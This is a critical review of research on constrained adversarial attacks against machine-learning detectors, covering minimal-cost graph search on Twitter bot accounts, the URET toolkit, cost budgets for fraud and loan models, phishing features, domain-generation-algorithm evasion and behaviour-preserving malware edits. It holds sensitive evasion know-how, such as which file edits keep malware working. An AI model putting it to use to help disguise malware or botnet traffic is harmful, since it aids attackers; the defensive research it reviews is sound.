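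Kulynych and colleagues measure a model's robustness on an input *x* by the minimal adversarial cost, min *C*(*x*, *x*′), where *C*(*x*, *x*′) is the lowest cost of any path from *x* to *x*′ in the graph. The minimum is taken over every *x*′ that the attacker can reach and the model misclassifies. The graph describes what the attacker can do and does not depend on the model, so a tester can compare several models on the same graph.

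The full graph is usually far too large to store, so a search program works out a node's neighbours only when it explores that node. The simplest exact method is uniform-cost search, which always picks the lowest-cost node it has reached but not yet explored. It gets to every lower-cost node before a higher-cost one, so the first misclassified node it picks has the minimum cost. The drawback is that it searches in every direction, including edits that make a bot look more like a bot.

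### A* on a small example

A* search ranks nodes by *g* + *h*, where *g* is the cost so far and *h* is an estimate of the remaining cost to a misclassified input.

Suppose a linear model gives a bot account a score of 16 and flags every account with a positive score. The attacker can make three kinds of purchase:

- a batch of replies costs $3 and lowers the score by 12;
- a batch of likes costs $2 and lowers it by 5;
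- an older account costs $7 and lowers it by 18, but the attacker can do this only once.

Replies lower the score the most per dollar, by 4 points. The attacker must therefore spend at least one dollar for every 4 points that remain, so the estimate is *h* = score/4 for any account that the model still flags.

| Account | Spent (*g*) | Score | Estimate (*h*) | *g* + *h* | Taken up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
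| original | $0 | 16 | $4.00 | $4.00 | first |
| replies | $3 | 4 | $1.00 | $4.00 | second |
| likes | $2 | 11 | $2.75 | $4.75 | third |
| replies and likes | $5 | −1 | $0 | $5.00 | fourth; search ends |
| likes twice | $4 | 6 | $1.50 | $5.50 | never |
| replies twice | $6 | −8 | $0 | $6.00 | never |
| older account | $7 | −2 | $0 | $7.00 | never |

The search ends when it selects an account that the model no longer flags, which here costs $5. (The table leaves out two combinations that include the older account and cost $9 and $10.) Any other successful route would have to pass through one of the accounts still waiting to be explored. Their totals are all above $5, and because *h* never overestimates, no route through an account can cost less than that account's total, so $5 is the minimum. Uniform-cost search would find the same route, but only after exploring the account with two batches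 of likes.

An estimate that is too high can make the search miss the cheapest route. If *h* were $2 per point, the account with replies would have an estimated total of $11 and the one with likes $24, so the search would accept the older account at $7. A greedy search, which takes the best-value edit at each step and never goes back, also misses the cheapest route because it would buy replies twice, for $6 in all.

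For real classifiers, Kulynych and colleagues get a safe estimate by ignoring the graph and letting every feature vary freely. If a linear model computes *f*(*x*) = *w*·*x* + *b* and misclassification begins at *f* = 0, the distance from *x* to the decision boundary is |*f*(*x*)| / ‖*w*‖\*. The norm ‖*w*‖\* depends on how the tester measures cost. If cost is the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes, then ‖*w*‖\* is the largest absolute weight, because changing only the feature with that weight moves the score most for a given cost.

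The proof that this never overestimates has two steps. First, real inputs are only some of the points in the continuous space, so the nearest misclassified real input cannot be closer than the nearest misclassified point. Second, a path made of several edits cannot be shorter than the direct distance between its ends. The second step requires each edge's weight to equal the distance between its two feature vectors, so the proof does not cover arbitrary weights.

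### Minimal changes to bot accounts

Kulynych and colleagues tested the method on 1,289 Twitter accounts with fewer than 1,000 followers. They trained a logistic regression on 1,160 of them, and it correctly classified 88 percent of the other 129, against a baseline of 65 percent. They sorted the values of each numerical feature into 20 brackets. Each edit moves a feature to the next bracket up or down, or adds or removes one of the apps the account has used to post.

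The attack started from the 41 test accounts that the model labelled as bots. On average, it took 2.2 edits to change the label and 3.9 to make the model at least 75 percent confident that the account was human. In one case, the model's confidence that an account was human rose from 12 to 54 percent when the account stopped using one category of app and its count of favourites moved up a bracket.

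These minimal costs were up to 26 times the unconstrained distance to the boundary for the basic attack, and up to 486 times for the high-confidence attack. Large ratios arise when an account lies almost on the boundary, because a tiny fractional change would be enough in the continuous space, but the smallest real edit moves a feature by a whole bracket. That could explain the 26. The 486 is harder to explain, because an account labelled as a bot has to go from below 50 percent to 75 percent and so cannot start right next to its goal. Each maximum may reflect a single account, so it is a poor guide to the typical gap.

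The number of edits is also a crude measure of effort. Some of the attacks with the fewest edits move an account up one age bracket, from about 1,177–1,270 days to 1,270–1,384. That counts as one edit, the same as no longer using an app, but it could mean waiting three months.

A* explored up to 32 times fewer nodes than uniform-cost search. This reduction depended on measuring cost with the L1 norm, under which each edit costs 2 and the distance to the boundary averaged 2.18. Under the L∞ norm, each edit costs 1 but the distance averaged only 0.059, so the distance estimate hardly affected the ranking of nodes and A* behaved much like uniform-cost search.

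Multiplying the estimate by a number greater than 1 makes the search faster but less exact. With a factor of 5, the attack found can cost up to five times the minimum. In practice, every basic attack found this way had the minimum cost, and the search took about a thousandth of the time. Hill climbing, which keeps only the best node at each step, also found the minimum for every basic attack, and its high-confidence attacks cost at most 1.2 times the minimum. For this classifier, exact search was mainly useful for proving that the quicker searches had found minimum-cost basic attacks, which they could not establish on their own.

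Attacks that make the fewest edits often rely on quirks of one model. Kulynych and colleagues tested the altered accounts on four other classifiers, which mislabelled 38 to 74 percent of the basic ones and 84 to 100 percent of the high-confidence ones. An attacker who cannot examine the real detector therefore has good reason to make the extra edits that high-confidence accounts require.

They also used the graph to protect people from a classifier. Someone who watches encrypted internet traffic can train a model to guess from the pattern of packets whether a user is visiting a censored website. The search could change a recording of traffic only by inserting dummy packets. The 577 recordings had 1,750 packets on average, and hill climbing, guided only by the classifier's output, fooled the classifier on all of them by adding 12 packets on average and 52 at most. Existing defences added up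 to 3,000 packets, and all but one succeeded only 70 to 80 percent of the time. The comparison favours the search because it adapted each recording to one known classifier. Its result is also only an upper limit on the minimum number of packets needed, because hill climbing could have missed a smaller set.

### How URET searches

Eykholt and colleagues use the same kind of graph in their toolkit, URET, but do not aim for the minimum-cost attack. The user chooses how to score an altered input, how to rank the possible edits, and how to search.

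The search usually scores an input by the model's loss, which rises as the model gets closer to changing its answer. It can instead use the distance between the input's features and a target feature vector.

URET has four ways of ranking edits:

- **Random** ranking picks edits without scoring them.
- **Exhaustive** ranking, which the toolkit calls brute force, makes every possible edit and runs the model on each result.
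- A **lookup table** stores how much each edit raised the score on average in a set of training examples. It ignores the current input, so an edit that usually helps gets a high rank even where it would do harm.
- A **guide model**, trained by reinforcement learning, looks at the current input and predicts which edits will help, including edits that only help in combination with later ones.

Beam search keeps the highest-scoring inputs at each step and edits them again. The user sets how many inputs to keep (the width) and how many edits to allow in a row (the depth). With a width of 1, it is a greedy search. The other option, simulated annealing, tries random sequences of edits for a fixed time. Early on, it often accepts a sequence that lowers the score, which can help it escape a dead end, but it does so less often as time runs out.

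### The mortgage experiment

Eykholt and colleagues tested five existing models that approve or reject US mortgage applications, using data that lenders reported for 2018. They attacked 1,000 approved and 1,000 rejected applications. Each application had 13 features, and the attacker could change the seven categorical fields described earlier. Beam search kept five inputs at each step and made at most two edits. Simulated annealing could make up to three edits and had one second per application. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

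| Model | Accuracy | Random | Exhaustive | Lookup table | Guide model | Simulated annealing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 91 | 38 | 92 | 89 | 81 | 97 |
| Gradient boosting | 95 | 14 | 58 | 26 | 52 | 57 |
| Logistic regression | 69 | 34 | 100 | 69 | 88 | 100 |
| Random forest | 81 | 27 | 100 | 70 | 86 | 75 |
| Neural network | 83 | 36 | 100 | 94 | 71 | 97 |

Exhaustive ranking changed the predictions of four of the models on at least 92 percent of applications. Most of these successes needed little searching. Successful attacks on the logistic regression used 1.05 edits on average, and since the limit was two, about 95 percent of them used only one. Gradient boosting, the most accurate model, was the hardest to attack, but one edit was enough to change its prediction on roughly half of the applications.

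Eykholt and colleagues write that the guide model succeeds more often than the lookup table, but it succeeded less often against the decision tree and the neural network. It was also slower than exhaustive ranking against three of the five models. Exhaustive ranking tries all 22 single edits, so a shortcut saves time only when each prediction is slow. For the random forest, exhaustive ranking took 1.46 seconds per application and the guide model took 0.04. Slow predictions probably also explain why simulated annealing, with its one-second limit, succeeded on only 75 percent of applications against that model.

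Beam search against the gradient boosting model failed on 42 percent of applications, but this does not show that those decisions are safe. The seven fields allow 207 ways to alter an application in one or two edits. Beam search tries all 22 single edits but continues from only five of them, so it may miss a successful pair. Checking all 207 would have taken little longer. Even with no limit on edits, each application has only 5,376 versions, few enough to compute the exact minimum number of edits needed, as in the bot experiment.

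The success rates also combine different kinds of change. Half of the applications were initially approved, so a successful attack on one of them got it rejected, which no applicant would want. The table does not show how often the attacks turned a rejection into an approval, or which fields they changed, although changing race or gender means something quite different from changing the length of the loan.

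### Edits with a price

In a second version of the bot experiment, Kulynych and colleagues measured attacks in dollars instead of number of edits. Online services charged about $2 for a tweet or a reply and $0.025 for a like or a retweet. The attacker could buy more of these four actions but change nothing else. The cheapest successful attack cost $0.02 and the average one $35.70. But only 70 percent of the accounts had a successful attack at any price, and only 19 percent had one that reached 75 percent confidence. The average excludes accounts with no successful attack, so on its own it makes the detector look weaker than it is.

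The dollar figures are lower limits, because each price covers only the distance to the near edge of the next bracket. Actual costs may be well above these limits, since the model uses the average number of likes per tweet. Raising that average by one on an account with 50 tweets takes 50 likes, or $1.25.

Kireev and colleagues, who proposed limiting attacks by cost instead of similarity, define the utility of a successful attack as the attacker's gain minus the cost. An attacker who wants a profit of at least *τ* can then spend up to the gain minus *τ*, so the budget varies with the gain instead of being the same for every attack. If *τ* is $50, the attacker can spend up to $150 to get a $200 fraudulent payment past a detector, and up to $1,950 for a $2,000 payment.

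In an experiment on card fraud, changing the type of device cost $0.10, a new email address $0.20 and a different type of payment card $20. With a budget of $10, the attack succeeded 45 percent of the time, averaged over three models. That budget covers only a new device and a new email address, so each of these successes cost at most $0.30. Raising the budget to $30, enough to change the card type as well, increased the success rate to 57 percent.

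The cost model for home loans covers 26 kinds of change, priced from $0.10 for applying on a different day of the week to $1,000 for a false diploma. It also includes "piggybacking", in which an applicant pays to share the credit record of someone with a good history. Each deal is assumed to move the applicant's credit score halfway to the maximum of 1, so going from *x* to *x*′ takes log₂((1 − *x*)/(1 − *x*′)) deals. At an assumed $10,000 per deal, it costs $10,000 to go from 0.9 to 0.95 or from 0.5 to 0.75, and $20,000 to go from 0.5 to 0.875, which no norm on the change in score would produce.

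The estimates of gain are less convincing than the estimates of cost. The average attack on the home-loan models made a profit of $400,000 to $600,000, but this counts the whole loan as gain. That is right for a fraudster who plans to disappear with the money but far too high for a borrower who repays it. For Twitter bots, Kireev and colleagues subtract the cost in dollars from the number of followers, which values each follower at exactly one dollar.

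Kireev and colleagues search greedily, choosing at each step the edit that most increases the model's confidence in the wrong answer per dollar. Greedy search does not guarantee the cheapest path, although Dyrmishi and colleagues describe the attack that way in their review. On the card data, Kireev and colleagues compared it with uniform-cost search. At least half of the greedy attacks had the minimal cost, but the average was 1.8 times the minimum, and a few cost more than 100 times the minimum. A defender who used the greedy costs to measure robustness would greatly overestimate it for those few transactions.

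### Time instead of money

Sometimes time, rather than money, limits an attacker. In *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection*, Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues (2026) score edits to phishing websites by how long they take. A change that the attacker can make within a day scores one unit, and a change that takes several weeks, such as building up a record of visitors, scores four. They chose time because phishing campaigns are short, with a median length of under 21 hours in earlier research.

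Allagan and colleagues' data describe 11,055 websites by 30 features, each with the value −1 (suspicious), 0 (neutral) or 1 (legitimate). The attacker can only raise values. Each step costs one unit for a superficial feature, such as the form of the web address, and four for a feature that depends on outside records, such as the age of the domain. They ran uniform-cost search on 300 phishing sites that all four of their models had detected.

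The median minimal cost was 2, the cost of making one superficial feature look legitimate, for every model from logistic regression to XGBoost. Three features accounted for 82 to 96 percent of the edits in the lowest-cost attacks, depending on the model. Training on eight mostly high-cost features did not raise the median, because one of them was the site's security certificate, which an attacker can get for free within a day.

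Allagan and colleagues conclude that robustness depends on the cost of changing the features and not on the type of model. Their experiment supports this for the four models they trained, but their theorem proves only that if some share of detected sites can evade a model with one edit at the lowest cost, then at least that share has a minimal evasion cost no higher than the cost of that edit. This is true almost by definition. It does not rule out another model that gives the low-cost features so little weight that few sites can evade it this way, although that model might be less accurate. The experiment also edited only feature vectors and did not build the altered websites.

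### Who sets the prices

All of these results depend on prices that the experimenters chose, some taken from advertisements and some guessed. Kireev and colleagues call their scenarios hypothetical and say that several prices are only examples. In the same paper, every change of email address costs $0.20, while in their later work the price depends on the provider.

Defenders usually have to estimate costs that attackers know. Kireev and colleagues point out that a lower limit on these costs is enough. If a model resists every attack that a budget allows at low costs, it also resists every attack the same budget allows at higher costs, because raising costs only removes options. Overestimating costs is dangerous. When they trained a home-loan model to resist attackers with $10 and then attacked it with a budget of $1,000, the attacker made a large profit.

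Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim (2026), in *When Is a Relation Worth Trusting?*, prove that the same holds for any detector. Overestimating the attacker's costs can make a detector look more robust than it is, but never less. If a defender knows only a range for each cost, testing with the lowest value in every range covers all the other possibilities. Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim also show that only the ratio of costs to budget matters, since doubling both leaves the attacker with the same options. If the ranges are wide, though, a defender who assumes the lowest costs may stop using features that would have been safe.

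The paper studies fraud detectors that use links between accounts or reviews, such as a shared device. A link can be good evidence of fraud and still be easy to fake or hide. Across six datasets, the paper compares detectors trained on unaltered links with versions that ignored links. Under attack, the detectors that used links did worse in 58 of 90 settings. The costs of manipulation were again assumed, and the paper states that it does not study the actual costs.

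Even rough prices can help a defender decide which changes to make harder. According to Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim, raising the price of one kind of change doesn't make the cheapest attack more expensive if at least one of the cheapest attacks doesn't use that change. In the small bot example, the cheapest attack combined replies and likes for $5. Doubling the price of an older account leaves the cheapest attack at $5. Doubling the price of likes raises it only to $6, because the attacker buys a second batch of replies instead, and doubling the price of replies raises it to $7. Replies also gave the attacker the most points per dollar. Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim found that a similar measure, a link's influence on the detector divided by the cost of manipulating it, picked the best type of link to protect in 15 of 16 cases. Choosing the most informative type, or the cheapest to manipulate, was right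 in at most 7 cases.

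## Domain names

A domain name is a short string, and published standards define which strings are allowed, so domain names are among the easiest objects to edit validly. It is harder to establish what an edited name has in common with the original.

### Names, botnets and detectors

*RFC 9499* (Hoffman and Fujiwara, 2024), one of the numbered documents that set out internet standards and practices, defines a domain name as an ordered list of labels. The name "www.example.com" has the labels "www", "example" and "com". The last label is the top-level domain. People and companies register names under it, usually through a business called a registrar. To reach a named machine, a program looks up the machine's numerical address in the Domain Name System (DNS). If the name doesn't exist, the DNS returns an error called NXDOMAIN.

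Computers in a botnet have to contact a server that their operator controls. If the malware contained one fixed address, defenders could block it. *Towards Robust Domain Generation Algorithm Classification* (Drichel, Meyer and Meyer, 2024) describes how malware avoids this with a domain generation algorithm (DGA), which produces a huge number of pseudo-random names. The operator knows which names to expect and registers a few of them, and each infected computer tries one name after another until it finds a registered one. To prevent contact with the server, defenders have to block every name.

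Some classifiers are designed to recognise generated names from the string alone. Older ones use features chosen by experts, and newer ones are neural networks that learn directly from the characters. Other classifiers also use context, such as the number of failed lookups a computer makes. Drichel and colleagues cite string-only networks that, when nobody was trying to evade them, caught 99.98 percent of generated names and wrongly flagged 0.15 percent of ordinary ones.

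Ordinary names can also look generated. Lee, Jung and Jeong (2026) report in *DRIFT* that their classifier wrongly flagged "hexieshaanxi", a legitimate Chinese name with letter patterns that are unusual in English. It also flagged "jgpnis", which stands for the public transport service of Niš in Serbia, and names as short as "hat", which contain very little information for a classifier to use.

### The formation rules

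*RFC 1035* (Mockapetris, 1987) recommends a form for labels that would cause few problems for other software. A label should start with a letter, end with a letter or digit, and have only letters, digits and hyphens in between. Labels can have at most 63 characters and are not case-sensitive. A later standard also allowed a digit at the start.

*RFC 5890* (Klensin, 2010) restates these rules and lists "xyz-" as a label that breaks them, because a hyphen can't come first or last. Labels with hyphens in both the third and fourth positions are reserved. The only ones in use begin with "xn--" and encode names that contain non-ASCII characters.

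These rules apply to names for machines. The DNS itself accepts any byte in a label, and some records use labels with underscores, such as "_tcp". A tester therefore has to decide what a name is for before judging whether it is valid.

The top-level domain needs a separate rule because an attacker can pick any existing one but can't create a new one by editing letters. For example, changing "com" to "c0m" gives a well-formed label, but no such top-level domain exists. Eykholt and colleagues therefore exclude the top-level domain from their edits.

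Sometimes the fixed part is longer than the last label. For example, customers can register names under "com.au", so a program that protects only "au" could turn "example.com.au" into "example.con.au", which belongs under a different domain. Hoffman and Fujiwara point out that nothing in a name shows where such an ending begins, so software has to consult an outside list. Lee and colleagues instead used simple rules, which agreed with a standard tool on 96 percent of names. Most of the disagreements involved platforms such as Blogspot, where customers get names under the platform's own domain.

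### Counting the possible names

Eykholt and colleagues use the number of possible names to explain why nobody could store the whole transformation graph. They give it as up to

Σ 36 × 37^(i−1), for lengths *i* from 3 to 63.

The first character can be any of 26 letters or ten digits, which gives 36 choices. Each later character can also be a hyphen, which gives 37. But the formula allows 37 choices for the last character too, so it also counts names that end in a hyphen.

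For three-character names, the formula gives 36 × 37 × 37 = 49,284. Allowing only letters and digits at the end gives 36 × 37 × 36 = 47,952. The other 1,332 strings end in a hyphen. The proportion is the same at every length, so one in 37 strings in the published count, or about 2.7 percent, is invalid. The formula 36² × 37^(i−2) excludes these strings but still counts labels with reserved pairs of hyphens.

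The mistake doesn't affect the argument, because the published figure of about 6 × 10^98 is an upper limit. The hyphen rule matters more for the edits. Eykholt and colleagues insert only letters and digits, so their edits never add a hyphen, but a deletion can leave one at the end, as when "shop-x" becomes "shop-". The limits they describe for this task, on the number of edits and the share of characters deleted, would not prevent that.

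### What an edited name preserves

A loan description usually still describes the same loan after one letter is changed, but a domain name becomes a different address. "Semantics-preserving" therefore can't mean that the edited domain name still refers to the same thing. A tester who uses the term might be claiming that the edited name is a valid string, that someone could register it, or that it still serves its user.

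A program can check whether a string is a valid domain name without looking anything up, but whether someone can register it depends on the registrar's rules and on whether the name is already taken. There are about 1.8 million valid four-character labels, while Drichel and colleagues cite 160.8 million registrations under "com" in 2023, so an edit to "lfjx.com" could easily produce a name that belongs to somebody else. There are far more possible longer names. Even if all 160.8 million registered names had seven characters, they would take up only 0.2 percent of the possible seven-character names.

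An edited domain name still works for a botnet operator only if the infected computers look it up and the operator knows which name they will try. If a tester edits one name on a list while the malware keeps looking up the original, the edited name is useless to the operator. Its original label also no longer applies, because the label depends on who is behind the name rather than on how it looks, as with Twitter bots.

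Drichel and colleagues set four goals for an attack's new names: they should fool the classifier, satisfy the standards and common registrar rules, be unregistered, and contain few duplicates. Duplicates matter because an attack that turned 1,000 generated names into the same ordinary-looking name would have a success rate of 100 percent, but a defender could stop it by blocking that one name. The new names do not have to resemble the old ones, since people rarely see the lookups that an infected computer makes.

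Tests that alter ordinary domain names do not represent attacks, since the owner of "example.com" has no reason to change a letter to make the name look like one used by malware. The closest real event is probably a typing mistake. When someone enters "exmaple.com", their computer sends the misspelled name to the DNS, and a classifier that flags it raises a false alarm.

### URET's domain-name experiment

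Eykholt and colleagues tested a small neural network that computes 20 numerical features from each name and was 93 percent accurate on unaltered names. They attacked 1,000 generated and 1,000 ordinary names by adding, deleting or substituting letters and digits, with at most three edits per name. They searched for edits with beam search, which kept the three best names at each step, and with simulated annealing, which was limited to one second per name.

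They ran the experiment twice, guiding the search first by the model's loss and then by a target feature vector that a gradient attack had produced for each name.

| Method | Success, guided by loss | Seconds per name | Success, guided by target | Seconds per name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 23% | 0.09 | 27% | 0.09 |
| Exhaustive ranking | 85% | 0.36 | 56% | 22.8 |
| Lookup table | 45% | 0.28 | 50% | 12.4 |
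| Guide model | 70% | 0.40 | 43% | 0.61 |
| Simulated annealing | 62% | 1.00 | 26% | 1.00 |

With exhaustive ranking, the first version succeeded on 85 percent of names. Successful attacks used 1.24 edits on average, so most needed only one. Random ranking succeeded on only 23 percent, so the choice of edit matters a great deal. A ten-character label has 756 possible single edits with this alphabet (350 substitutions, 396 insertions and 10 deletions), compared with 22 for a mortgage application. The guide model's 70 percent is probably too high, because Eykholt and colleagues trained it on every name in the test set.

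The table combines generated names that passed as ordinary with ordinary names that the model flagged, and only the generated names that passed would help a botnet. The 85 percent result represents 1,700 of 2,000 names, so even if the attack succeeded on all 1,000 ordinary names, it must also have disguised at least 700 generated ones. The same calculation gives a minimum of 120 for the 56 percent result and zero for random ranking.

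Eykholt and colleagues suggest that success fell from 85 to 56 percent partly because some of the target vectors match no real name. Their use of cosine similarity to score edits may also have contributed. It compares the directions of two changes and ignores their size, so an edit that moves the features slightly in the right direction can outscore a larger one that would fool the model. However, the lookup table and random ranking both did slightly better with the target.

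These figures measure how often the toolkit found a string that changed the model's output. Eykholt and colleagues don't report whether anyone could have registered the edited names or how many of the names were duplicates.

### Three published attacks

Anderson, Woodbridge and Filar (2016), in *DeepDGA*, trained two neural networks against each other. One generated domain names that resembled those of popular websites, and the other tried to detect them. They wanted to know whether the generated names could prepare other classifiers for domain-generation algorithms that had not yet appeared. According to *Comprehensive Survey on Adversarial Examples in Cybersecurity* (2024), a separate random forest classifier detected fewer of the names with each round of training, but the decline levelled off after about three rounds.

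*CharBot* (2019) makes small changes to the names of legitimate sites without using a neural network. A classifier with hand-chosen features and several deep networks failed to detect most of the resulting names. *MaskDGA* (2019) alters the output of an existing generation algorithm without access to the target classifier. Retraining four classifiers on altered names improved detection somewhat. *CharBot* and *MaskDGA* both conclude that detectors probably need information beyond the characters in a name.

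That conclusion depends partly on the training data. *CharBot* used lists of popular websites as examples of ordinary names, as did most of the 14 earlier studies that Drichel and colleagues reviewed. Only two of the 14 used data from a real network. Drichel and colleagues report that classifiers trained on real failed lookups detected more than 99 percent of the names from *CharBot* and from another attack, DeceptionDGA. A classifier can appear vulnerable to an attack because the ordinary names in its training data were unrepresentative.

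### How far robust training helps

Drichel and colleagues tested 32 attacks on a neural network whose only input is the part of a domain name that its owner registers. They trained it on about 250,000 names, half from 84 generation algorithms and half from failed lookups at a German university. The attackers had full access to the model. Nineteen of the attacks made it miss nearly all generated names, and one of these hid 94 percent of them by changing a single character in each.

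They then hardened the network by training it on altered names and on altered versions of its internal representation of names. The effect varied widely. In the run they report in most detail, the share of names the network missed fell from 80 to 29 percent for one attack, but only from over 99 to 96 percent for the attack that changes single characters.

The hardened network was also tested on domain names from four earlier attacks that had no access to it. None of these names were in its training data, although its training included a version of MaskDGA.

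| Source of the names | Missed before hardening | Missed after hardening |
|---|---|---|
| DeepDGA | 25% | 18% |
| DeceptionDGA | 74% | 74% |
| KhaosDGA | 79% | 80% |
| MaskDGA | 78% | 48% |

Hardening helped most against the attack most like one in the training data, and did not help against DeceptionDGA or KhaosDGA. Drichel and colleagues call the hardened network "remarkably robust" against most of the attacks they studied, but these results make it hard to extend that claim to unfamiliar attacks. The figures come from one of five training runs, and the results against some attacks differed considerably between runs.

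Hardening removed some obvious weaknesses. Drichel and colleagues examined the successful attacks, found two statistical quirks in the training data, and wrote a simple test for each. The original network missed 99.9 percent of the names in one test and 96.0 percent in the other. The hardened network missed 40.0 and 2.4 percent, even though neither test was used in its training.

They also argue that some failures are unavoidable, because an attacker with full access and no limit on edits can eventually produce names that look exactly like ordinary ones.

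The hardened network also did slightly better on unaltered names. Drichel and colleagues tested both versions on 373 million failed lookups from a company's networks, recorded 17 months after the training data. At a threshold that flagged 0.1 percent of ordinary names, the original network detected 69.0 percent of generated names on average and the hardened one detected 73.3 percent. A 0.1 percent false-alarm rate would still produce about 373,000 false alarms from one month of lookups.

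New algorithms for generating domain names can evade a classifier even if they weren't designed to. Lee and colleagues trained three existing classifiers on names from single years between 2017 and 2025 and tested them on later years. The classifiers missed a sharply higher share of generated names as the gap between training and test years grew, and training on recent data helped only briefly. Drichel and colleagues, by contrast, found that their classifiers held up well over 17 months. The difference may be because Lee and colleagues covered a longer period, took their ordinary names from lists of popular sites, and included many algorithms that appear in their data only from 2024.

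Their own classifier first learns the structure of names without labels, by filling in hidden characters and restoring scrambled names to their original order. It processes each name as both characters and word fragments. Trained on names from 2017 to 2019, it reached an F1 score of 0.965 on names from 2020 to 2025. The F1 score combines the share of generated names caught with the share of alarms that are correct. This result is good evidence that the classifier handles new algorithms, but little evidence of how it would handle an attacker who edits names to fool this particular model.

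### Evidence from outside the string

Altering a botnet's domain names does not change how many lookups an infected computer makes. If a classifier flags 15 percent of the altered names and 1 percent of ordinary failed lookups, a computer that tries 200 altered names would trigger about 30 alarms, while one with 200 ordinary failures would trigger about two. An attack that succeeds on 85 percent of names could therefore still expose the infected computer. Drichel and colleagues recommend basing decisions on many classifications instead of one.

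Counting failed lookups works only if there are enough of them. Lee and colleagues note that some botnets don't use their generation algorithms until defenders take down the main server. Others generate so few names a day that the operator can register them all, which leaves no failed lookups. Registration records can help, but they are often incomplete, and an operator can register names long before using them.

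Using context also reduces privacy, because the detector has to record more about what each computer does. Drichel and colleagues cite several studies in which string-only classifiers performed at least as well as those that used context. However, equal performance on unaltered names does not imply equal performance under attack, because an attacker can change a string for free but has to pay to register every name on a list.

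## Executable files

An executable file contains a program that a computer can run directly. An altered malicious program that evades a classifier matters only if it can still do harm. Checking whether it can is much harder than checking the form of a domain name. *Creating Valid Adversarial Examples of Malware* (Kozák, Jureček and colleagues, 2023) lists 11 earlier attacks on malware classifiers. In seven of them, the researchers had not tested whether the altered programs still worked.

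### Three standards for a changed program

A changed program satisfies the file format if the operating system can read its parts. It runs if it starts and does not crash. It preserves behaviour if it still does everything the original did. *Learning to Look Benign* (Dautartas, Kurasova and colleagues, 2026) calls preserving behaviour the strongest and most realistic of these standards.

Ransomware, for example, encrypts a victim's files and demands payment, so a criminal can use an altered copy only if it still encrypts files. A copy with a valid format might crash as soon as it starts, or it might run but stop after failing to find any files.

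*On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Samples* (To, Le and colleagues, 2023) reports that all the selected altered files kept a valid format, but describes only "certain successes" in keeping them running and malicious.

Some researchers treat a valid format as evidence of preserved behaviour. *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025) describes four checks of file structure, each passed by 87 to 96 percent of altered files. It also reports "functionality preserved" figures of 26 to 28 percent. Each of these is the pass rate for a structural check multiplied by the attack's success rate (for example, 94.2 percent of 28.7 percent is 27.0 percent), so they don't measure whether any file ran. The combined pass rate of 92.4 percent is the average of the four rates. It can't be the share of files that passed all four checks,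 because only 87.3 percent passed one of them.

### Why some changes leave behaviour alone

A program file usually contains material the running program does not need. Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026) explain in *EXE-Bench*, a comparison of 30 Windows malware classifiers, that the Windows format keeps some parts only for compatibility with older systems. The loader, the part of the operating system that starts programs, ignores some other data. A classifier that reads the whole file may still give weight to this material.

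Published edits to executable files include adding unused data, adding or renaming sections, adding imports (entries in the list of outside functions a program can call), changing descriptive fields, and compressing the program.

Adding content to an executable is usually safer than deleting it, because the original instructions remain and the new material does not run. Code that looks unused may be needed in a situation the researcher has not seen, such as an error or a particular date, so deleting it can cause a failure much later. Eykholt and colleagues cite this kind of risk to explain why one earlier attack on malware classifiers could only add features.

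Additions can still break a program. Parts of a program refer to each other by position, so an insertion that moves something will break the program unless the editing software updates every reference. Some programs also read their own files, for example to check for alterations, so even data that the loader ignores can affect how they run. *A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis* (2021) states that changing a single byte can stop a program from running.

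According to *Adversarial EXEmples* (2020), earlier attackers either changed only the unused areas of a file, which may have limited their success, or edited more freely and then had to run the modified files to find and discard broken ones.

### How researchers check behaviour

Dautartas and colleagues argue that their attack, which only adds imports, preserves behaviour by construction. Adding a few imports cut the share of malware that a classifier detected from 87.5 to 30 percent. But when Kozák and colleagues used three toolkits to add an import to 100 working programs, only 20, 42 or 66 of them still behaved as before, depending on the toolkit. Faults in the software that makes an edit can break a program even when the edit is harmless in principle.

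Running the original and altered programs on the same inputs is a less reliable test of whether behavior was preserved for malware than for a calculator, whose correct answers are known. Malware rarely has a specification, and it may act only when its operator's server sends a command. If that server no longer exists, both versions will do nothing, so a broken copy could pass the test.

A third method is to run both versions in a sandbox, an isolated system that records what a program does, and compare the recordings. *Generic Black-Box End-to-End Attack* (2017) compared the type, order and return values of each program's function calls, but not the data passed to each function. It excluded the calls that the attack had added. All 18,000 altered files passed. The researchers also confirmed that one altered ransomware program still encrypted files, which is more direct evidence that it could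 do harm.

Sandboxes miss some behaviour. Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026) give three reasons in *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*: a single run follows only one path through a program, sandboxes stop each run after a limited time, and some malware detects the sandbox and hides or delays its harmful actions. For any of these reasons, the two recordings could match even if the programs would behave differently on a victim's computer.

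Ordinary variation between runs can also make a working file look broken. Even with five runs of each version, *Tarallo* found that behaviour was preserved in only 89 percent of cases, and suggests that such variation may explain some of the other 11 percent. Given such variation, it is surprising that none of the 18,000 files in the 2017 study failed by chance.

### Counting the broken files

Running every altered file takes a long time, and the 2021 survey calls it "inefficient and unrealistic". Kozák and colleagues instead tested each kind of edit in advance on 100 harmless Windows programs. They avoided malware because it might behave differently in a sandbox.

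They ran each program three times before the edit and three times after, recording its function calls, the processes it started, and any matches with a list of known behaviour patterns. An edited program passed if at least two of these three records agreed closely with the original's. The table compares their editing software with three earlier toolkits.

| Editing software | Kinds of edit tested | Programs still working after the worst edit | After the best edit |
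|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier toolkit A | 11 | 4 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Earlier toolkit B | 4 | 42 of 100 | 99 of 100 |
| Earlier toolkit C | 7 | 75 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Kozák and colleagues | 10 | 66 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

The same kind of edit left only 4 programs working in toolkit A but 98 in Kozák and colleagues' version. A paper that only names the kind of edit it used therefore gives little evidence that its edited files still worked.

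Even these counts may be too high. Kozák and colleagues say two kinds of record must match, but their published pseudocode adds up the matches from all three runs. As printed, it would pass a program whose process list matched in two runs even if its function calls never matched.

They also tested edits one at a time, while an attack may combine many. If each edit independently left 98 percent of programs working, only about 82 percent would still work after ten edits. Real failures probably aren't independent, since a program that survives an edit once may well survive it again, but testing single edits doesn't show how many programs would survive a combination.

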